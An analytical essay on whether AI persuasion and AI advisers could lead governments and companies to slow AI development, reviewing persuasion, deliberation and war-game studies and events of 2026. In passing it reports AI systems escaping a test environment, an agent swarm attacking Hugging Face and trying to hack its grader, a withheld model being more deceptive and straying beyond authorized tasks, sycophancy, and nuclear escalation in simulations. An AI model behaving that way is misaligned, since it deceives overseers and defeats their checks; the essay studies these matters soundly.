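Whether to slow AI development is partly a question of values, so it resembles an ordinary political issue more than a conspiracy theory. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes AI persuasive on such issues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

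Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, filling the conversation with facts worked best. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than a point.

However, the models were less accurate when instructed to persuade with facts. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

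The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. An honest adviser might therefore lose little persuasiveness by checking its facts, but a campaign that cared only about persuasion would have no reason to check them.

Such a campaign wouldn't need a leading AI company's help either. The researchers trained a model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies from a small model that anyone can download. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Both supporters and opponents of a pause could afford to use this method.

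Election campaigns are a harder test, because voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that favored one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian or Polish election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The conversations changed people's preferences more than video ads typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), AI persuaders can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful, because models contain more information about some subjects than others.

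By mid-2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and many were paid, whereas a voter at home can close the window after one message.

Voters may also resist an AI that they think has a political agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less convincing when it seemed politically biased. This resistance gives people some protection against propaganda, but it also means that opponents of restraint could make an honest AI less convincing just by persuading people that it was biased.

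### From agreeing to acting

Many people already want AI development to slow down, so a tool that got them to act could matter more than one that changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After about seven minutes with an AI that encouraged them to sign, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than a control group in the first study, and 19.7 points in the second. People counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

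The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their views, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Helping them plan exactly when and how to act got more signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies got the most. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

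That is encouraging for the public route, since AI safety has many supporters who have never contacted a politician. But it also suggests that an adviser that only explains the risks, however well, may leave a worried person as inactive as before. If its designers add techniques for getting people to act, it becomes more of a campaigner, and users may have less reason to trust its analysis.

People may also sign a petition without treating its issue as a priority. The chatbot got people to sign for causes that had little in common, and each person considered only one of them. If every campaign used a similar chatbot, legislators would receive more petitions about everything, and AI might rank no higher among voters' concerns than it does now. To test whether AI had become a higher priority, researchers would have to ask people to rank it against other issues, then check months later whether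 it had affected their vote.

### How the Habermas Machine finds agreement

AI could also help people work out what they want together. In Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind describe a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a small group, usually of five people, write a statement that they can all support. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works as follows:

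1. Each person spends five minutes writing down their opinion and their reasons in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
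5. The system writes new drafts that take the criticism into account, and the group ranks those too.

The simulated election uses full rankings so that similar drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age and two don't. If only first choices counted, the three supporters might split two to one between two nearly identical drafts, and the opposing draft would tie for first with two votes. With full rankings, the supporters can put both of their drafts above the opposing one.

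Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform professional mediators. People chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. The revisions gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

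The process brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. It didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

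The participants may not have become better informed, because the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts and the assembly heard no expert testimony. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a pause would switch off existing chatbots, the system could write a polished statement based on that mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, whose views would then count for less.

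The trials also measured agreement, but AI limits in the United States mainly lack salience. A statement that 200 people endorsed would do little to raise their salience unless newspapers covered it or a politician had promised to act on it. The system could be more useful for choosing what to ask for, because a mediated discussion could establish which conditions people would accept and how long a delay they would tolerate.

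### Teaching people about AI risk

Controlled tests of AI tools that teach people about AI risk are hard to find. A few studies have tested written arguments or talks instead, with mixed results.

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts showed arguments for AI risk to about 500 Americans and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. People found all the arguments about equally compelling, including one that served as a control. The argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners often use it. Reading an argument raised people's estimates of the danger by only 1.3% on average, and the estimates tended to fall when the researchers added counterarguments.

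A live event had a larger effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares in a discussion after the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose by 12 points among those who knew little about the subject. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs.

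Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no control group or follow-up. The event may also have gone better than the written survey because Soares could answer counterarguments. An AI tool could also answer them, which is a reason to test one properly.

*We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to convince people that AI could kill everyone. Its developers considered about a third of its replies basically perfect. They judged its success by users' own ratings, which can't show how those people would have answered without it. A discussion of the project in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* also raised the concern that the people who respond may be unusual.

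One reader told the chatbot that people should stop building superintelligence because it was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded. The chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded. The reader already supported stopping, so the two disagreed only about how certain the disaster was. A good adviser would have treated that as an open question, whereas this chatbot is the kind of tool Goldhaber warned against.

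Research on messaging creates a similar temptation to favor the topics that motivate people most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, then discussing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then turning to future catastrophes. This may be good advice for a speech, but an AI adviser should answer a user who asks how likely extinction is, even if talking about jobs would be more likely to get that user to a protest.

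### What developers might train away

AI companies' incentive to play down the danger could affect their AI advisers through ordinary training. Developers train their models partly by comparing possible answers and rewarding the ones rated higher. If someone asks whether it is safe to keep building more powerful AI, one possible answer is that the risk is serious and development should slow down. Another is that experts disagree and companies are working on safety. If the company tells its raters to prefer answers that sound balanced, the second will usually be rated higher. After thousands of such comparisons, the model may play down the danger even when the evidence for it is strong, although nobody at the company intended to mislead anyone.

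Users would struggle to notice unsound information from an AI tool. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, a few exchanges with a deliberately biased chatbot shifted Americans' political opinions, though the researchers measured only the immediate effect.

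These results show that a developer could influence opinion about AI this way, but they don't show that any developer has. A model could also be biased toward exaggerating the danger, which might benefit its developer if strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more, or if customers took the danger as a sign of how powerful its products were.

### Different answers for different users

The bias of a sycophantic AI tool depends on who is asking. A worried teacher might hear that AI development is reckless, while an investor asking the same question might hear that the fears are overblown. Both would become more confident, and their views would move further apart.

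The best direct test of this effect is somewhat reassuring. In another trial, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed. People who researched political topics with this version learned as much as people who used the ordinary one. But the sessions were short, and the researchers tested knowledge of facts. Nobody can look up how many years of delay would be worthwhile, so a flattering answer to that question is harder to detect.

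Competition between companies may encourage flattery. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people found the AI more collaborative when it argued for a theory they had half believed than when it argued against it. A company that judges its models by user ratings could easily end up rewarding agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. Flattery can also develop during a conversation. The developers of the chatbot about AI risk admitted that it sometimes became sycophantic after many exchanges, even though they had designed it to change people's minds.

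If people chose AI advisers that shared their politics, as many do with news channels, rival systems could divide the public by giving each side sophisticated arguments for what it already believed. This could happen even if each system gave all its users the same answer. For example, one party's voters might consult a model that recommended a pause in AI development, while the other party's voters consulted one that warned a pause would help China.

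For governments, disagreement between advisers could be worse than having no advice. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to race, the worst outcome for either was to hold back while its rival raced. That might happen if one government's adviser put the chance of disaster at 20% and the other's put it at zero. If the advisers cited the same public record of evidence and stated exactly where they disagreed, each government could at least see why its rival had reached a different conclusion.

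### How to test an adviser

Published tests of what leading models say about slowing AI are even harder to find than tests of AI tools that teach people about the risk. A few simple experiments could provide scores for Forethought's proposed rankings of AI systems.

Testers could ask a model the same question while posing as different users. If it gave an enthusiast a 5% chance of catastrophe and a worried parent a 25% chance, the 20-point gap would measure its sycophancy. They could also have the model grade a company's safety plan, sometimes with its own developer's name on the plan and sometimes with a rival's. A fair model would give both versions the same grade.

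A model that always gave the same wrong answer would pass both tests. To catch such a model, testers could score its past forecasts about AI progress and regulation, many of which have clear outcomes within a year. They could also show informed people on both sides its summary of the case for a pause and ask them what it left out. This would help catch misleading answers made up entirely of true statements, which ordinary fact-checking misses.

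Developers could train their models to do well on any test they knew about, so outsiders would need to keep changing the questions. A good score would also be weak evidence that people learn anything from the model. To find out, researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to discuss either AI policy or something else with it. Months later, they could compare what the two groups knew, how confident they were, how they ranked AI against other issues and whether they had contacted a representative.

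### Millions of users and one leader

A slight bias matters most in a tool with millions of users, because it pushes all of them the same way. Even so, the number of users would limit its effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation moved people by about 9.4 points on average. If 40% of that shift lasted for a month, and 21% of adults had such a conversation about AI, average national opinion would shift by about 0.8 points (9.4 × 0.4 × 0.21). That could decide a close referendum, but it is small compared with the majorities that already favor caution. Sycophancy could do more harm to the public route by moving citizens further apart, which would make it harder for them to demand the same thing.

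Occasional mistakes are a bigger problem when an AI tool advises a leader than when it informs the public. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a serious error, which is as likely to exaggerate the danger as to play it down. If 10 million people each got one answer, about 100,000 would get a bad one, but the errors in each direction would roughly cancel out in a national poll. If a president got a bad answer just before a decision, there would be no opposite error to offset it.

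Leaders who rely on confidential briefings are more exposed to omissions than voters, who may hear the other side from a neighbor or a newspaper. But leaders have staff who can check a briefing's sources. The staff could also put the same question to models from several developers and ask one official to look for what all of them left out. The models might still share a mistake, since developers train them on much of the same text.

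## Whether leaders heed warnings, and what they then do

Good advice leads to restraint only if somebody in power acts on it. The most encouraging evidence that officials do act comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings.

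Another experiment tested whether a briefing would change policy. Researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention of municipalities and presented research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Officials also received a printed summary, according to Columbia Business School. Between 15 and 24 months later, the session had raised the chance that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, or 33%, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 40%.

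One meeting and a short document changed policy in about one in ten towns. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and don't need another government's cooperation. A president who slows AI development may give up economic growth and anger investors, and the result may still depend on what a rival does.

### What moves officials

Officials' preferences about evidence would also count against a warning about superintelligence. *All a-board* (2023) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 state and local education officials. They valued findings from several sites, from large samples and from places like their own. They were more likely to change their minds when the research came with a clear description of how it was done. An AI tool could easily write such a description, but it could not provide findings from several sites, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

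Bad news may also have less effect than good news. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to estimate a program's effect, then showed them new results and asked them to estimate it again. Participants changed their estimates more after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

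If the same is true of AI, a minister who hears that AI will double economic growth may react more strongly than one who hears equally good evidence that it will add nothing. But the experiments concerned development programs, and a possible catastrophe might hold a minister's attention better than a disappointing school project.

Officials can also adopt measures that don't work. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, tested two ways to get people in Japan to walk more. Paying them added about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable incentives had no effect. The 2,400 local officials and private-sector employees they surveyed greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives. In a further experiment, policymakers cared about other outcomes as well as steps. A leader might similarly choose an AI safety measure that looks responsible and pleases several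 groups, whether or not it improves safety.

Officials often drop an idea even after testing it themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, most of which tested small changes to the wording or design of messages to residents. The cities later adopted the new version only 27% of the time. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages, but only 12% of the new messages.

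Leaders seem more likely to follow advice that relies on powers they already have. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026, it used export controls, which officials had applied to other technology for decades. To be useful, an AI adviser might therefore spend less effort proving the danger and more finding which existing law, agency or licensing process could impose a delay.

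### Leaders who already ask AI for advice

Some leaders consult AI systems openly. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether the government should do the complete opposite. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesperson said the prime minister didn't share sensitive information with the tools.

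Most known uses of AI in government are more mundane. Records that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025 showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The British government has also built Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to proposed policies into themes. In its first live test, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it found nearly the same themes as officials. The United Arab Emirates went further and announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026.

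The first step in the advisory route, getting AI-produced analysis to leaders, seems fairly reliable. But there is no publicly known case of AI advice leading a government or company to slow AI development. Leaders might not admit to one, since critics would ask who was really in charge. Still, the leaders who changed their minds in 2026 gave other reasons, and what AI systems had done mattered more to them than anything the systems had recommended.

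### How language models behave in simulated crises

Goldhaber hopes AI advisers will help rival governments avoid mistaken moves. Researchers have tested something close to this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models by having copies of each run eight imaginary countries, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. With every model, the countries tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and built up arms against one another. In rare cases, they launched nuclear weapons.

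Those models are now old, but the results from newer ones aren't reassuring. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end and much more aggressive when there was a deadline. That is a bad sign for advice about an AI race, because leaders may believe they have only months before a rival gets ahead.

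A person who plays a ruthless general in a game may give cautious advice in real life, and the same could be true of a model. Payne's models were also playing to win a contest, with no citizens to protect. A fairer test would have the model advise a human decision-maker and measure whether that person became more or less willing to escalate.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many particular actions. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A minister who used such a model to predict a hawkish rival's response could get roughly the same answer as for a peaceful rival.

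Developers can probably train much of this away, because they can run a simulated crisis thousands of times and score the results. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and a defense ministry that rewards its model for winning will get different advice from one that rewards it for avoiding war.

### What British lawmakers signed

There is no record of AI advice leading to restraint, so the closest evidence on whether advising leaders would work is how they have responded to warnings from people. In a British campaign, ControlAI's staff briefed more than 140 lawmakers, most of whom had never discussed extinction risk from AI before, and asked each to support a short public statement.

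By December 2025, more than 100 UK politicians from several parties had signed a statement on AI. They included members of both houses of Parliament, members of the devolved legislatures, and Des Browne, a former defense secretary. The signers praised specialized AI for science and medicine, warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

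That is an impressive result for a small group, and it shows that politicians don't automatically dismiss a blunt warning. But the statement asked for less than a pause, and signing it didn't commit anyone to vote for anything. The Labour government made its promise in 2024 and still hadn't introduced a bill when the number of signers passed 100. Ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so a backbencher convinced of the danger can ask questions and embarrass the government, but can't easily pass a law without the government's support.

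The briefings therefore seem to have changed what lawmakers are willing to say in public, and perhaps what they believe, but not yet policy. They might still matter later, because if an accident forced the government to act quickly, more than 100 lawmakers would already be on record in favor of strict rules.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

A much more powerful group issued a warning on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Three other AI leaders responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction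 was correct, though the details needed work.

In 2023, Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

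Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

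None of this amounted to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that President Trump dismissed fears of extinction two days before the essay appeared. The day after it appeared, reporters asked him whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He said that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help address the risks.

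Trump rejected the warning because he doubted the danger and thought that slowing down would hand the advantage to China even if there was some danger. An AI adviser could in principle help with his doubt by explaining the Hugging Face incident and answering his questions for as long as he liked. Better information alone wouldn't settle his concern about China, because Berkowitz found no similar change of heart there.

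### Doubts about the messengers

The people giving the warning also had a lot to gain. David Sacks, a Trump ally and AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies wanted public favor and a chance to set their own safety terms.

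*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly concluded that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

The suspicion is reasonable, though it doesn't show that the warning was wrong. It also creates a problem for AI advisers. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a president who distrusts Amodei has little reason to trust Anthropic's model when it repeats his argument. If the model contradicted Amodei, skeptics would quote it widely. A warning would be harder to dismiss if it came from a model that the government itself had tested and adapted, or if American and Chinese models gave the same answer.

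Sacks's challenge also had some merit. ABC News notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Amodei replied that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, and he wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver or legislation before addressing safety. The headline of ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) suggests that other parts of the industry rejected the call.

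### What the warnings achieved

Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. Before the meeting, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts expected no deal to slow AI and that both leaders seemed uninterested. The experts were right that there would be no deal, but the visit did produce steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which is one of the jobs Goldhaber imagined for AI advisers, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

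On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and it refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but said it was only a start.

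Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Three days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had also turned down appeals for cooperation with China.

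The government thus adopted the part of Amodei's plan that restricted companies least. This resembles the Japanese officials' enthusiasm for charitable incentives, since an accord can satisfy a demand for action before anyone knows whether it works. If outside evaluators get real access, they may uncover problems that make stronger rules easier to pass. But if companies choose friendly evaluators and ignore their findings, the accord could delay those rules by making them seem unnecessary.

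Public pressure didn't change the president's position either. Fortune reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll that closed the day before the accord. Garekar (2026) argues in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the president refuses to slow AI development because he sees AI leadership as a contest between the United States and China. Garekar expects no major legislation or global cooperation before a serious incident.

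One president's refusal is limited evidence about leaders in general. Trump already had a firm position, heard the warning largely through the press and had allies who disliked the man giving it. Segerie's trusted adviser would have started months earlier, in private. Still, anyone who hopes a clear warning from the best-informed people will be enough has to explain why this one wasn't.

The companies did more. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei also proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He accepted the danger and favored going slower, but he still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, and Anthropic is still building more powerful models.

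### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest act of restraint that autumn involved a single product. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

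This decision had several advantages that a national slowdown lacks. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, so its leaders didn't have to trust an outsider. They already had a standard to compare the results with, and only one company had to agree. The failure was also specific, and a list of times the model lied is harder to dispute than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The restraint delayed customers' access only by several weeks, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or building its successor.

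Basu summarizes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The company later acted on test results, after a public embarrassment. The embarrassment may explain the difference, or the later evidence may have been stronger. If it was the embarrassment, AI advisers would be most useful just after an accident, when leaders want to act and will probably use whatever analysis is ready.

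### Why a partly convinced government might race

Trump thought AI was so important that America had to win the AI race. Gideon Futerman, a researcher who writes about AI governance, argued in 2025 that this is the most dangerous view a government can hold, and that warnings could push a government into it.

Futerman describes three pathways to slower development:

1. **General worries.** Anger about jobs, children's safety, privacy and similar harms grows until politicians restrict AI. Few people need to believe in superintelligence.
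2. **Existential risk.** Leaders come to fear AI itself, perhaps after an alarming accident or because a president becomes personally frightened, and they accept ambitious measures such as a treaty with China.
3. **National security.** Officials conclude that superintelligence would threaten their country no matter who built it, including their own side, so they try to stop everyone.

Securitization affects all three. It means treating an issue as a matter of national survival, so that normal political limits no longer apply. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, the US government overrode objections about civil liberties that would usually have carried more weight. If leaders securitize AI, complaints about jobs and electricity bills may no longer slow its development, which would close the first pathway.

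The second pathway depends on what leaders think the threat is, because fearing AI systems is a reason to slow down but fearing China is a reason to speed up. Futerman cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. American and Soviet officials knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but the plan failed because each government feared the other more than it feared the weapons.

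That leaves the third pathway, which Futerman considers fragile. It requires officials to believe that a race would end badly even for the winner. They may instead decide that their own data centers are well protected, or that China is hiding some of its data centers. If even one step in the argument is weak, officials could conclude that they should speed up AI development instead of stopping it.

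Futerman therefore thinks a government is least safe when it understands how much power AI could bring but not how easily people could lose control of it. A government that barely thinks about advanced AI is moderately safe, because ordinary politics can still slow the technology, and one that fully understands the danger is safest.

Trump's remarks in September fit the bottom of the valley well. He also signed an order that month telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI," according to Basu. Futerman had hoped that people in Washington would learn to separate the general technology race with China, which may be healthy, from a race to superintelligence. Using one name for both makes the distinction harder to learn.

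### Replies to Futerman

The events of 2026 also suggest an answer to Futerman's worry. Trump was talking about beating China well before the company leaders asked him to slow down, so their warning can't have given him that idea. Governments learn how powerful AI is from news about rivals, companies that want contracts and generals who want weapons. If people worried about the danger kept quiet, leaders would still hear about AI's power, which encourages a race, without hearing about the danger.

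Security officials don't always choose to race either. Futerman himself cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles after concluding that building more would only provoke the other side. But the treaty limited large installations that satellites could photograph. Governments would need a comparable way to check data centers, so Futerman wants much more work on verification.

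Describing governments as more or less awake may also be misleading, and Futerman admits that the idea combines several things. A leader can hold any combination of three beliefs: that AI will be powerful, that people may lose control of it, and that a rival can be trusted to stop. A good briefing could start with loss of control and spend little time on the military advantages, which the leader would hear about from others.

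An AI adviser has less control over the order, because the leader asks the questions. A president who asks how to stay ahead of China will get an answer to that question. An honest system could add that staying ahead won't help if nobody can control the result, but a developer that wanted satisfied customers might train it to stick to the question.

### When a briefing does more harm than good

A briefing can do more harm than good on average even if it is more likely to lead to restraint than to a race. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of leading a government to choose restraint, which is worth +1, and a 0.2 chance of making the government race, which is worth −2. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.1.

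With these values, the briefing is worthwhile only if restraint is more than twice as likely as racing. Fairly small changes in the assumptions are enough to change the sign:

| Assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Restraint 0.3, racing 0.2, harm of racing −2 | −0.1 |
| Chance of restraint rises to 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Chance of racing falls to 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harm of racing falls to −1 | +0.1 |

How long each result lasts also matters. OpenAI's delay lasted weeks, but a government that builds a crash program, with its own budget and contractors, may keep it for decades. If restraint is easier to reverse than racing, +1 may be too high a value for restraint, which would make the briefing look worse.

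The biggest weakness of the calculation is that it assumes nothing would happen without the briefing. Suppose the government already had a 0.2 chance of racing because of what it hears from others. Saying nothing would then have an expected value of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. If the chances after the briefing are still 0.3 for restraint and 0.2 for racing, the briefing raises the expected value by 0.3, to −0.1. With those chances, the briefing helps whenever the government's chance of racing without it is above 0.05. By September 2026, that chance was clearly much higher in the United States, so the case for staying silent there had become weak.

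The concern that a private warning could start a race is stronger when the government has hardly thought about superintelligence and has no program to build it, because the race might not otherwise have happened. One way to lower the risk is to give rival governments the same briefing and tell each that the other has it. As in the earlier example of two governments, a leader has reason to hold back only if the rival will probably do the same, and a secret warning gives no grounds for expecting that.
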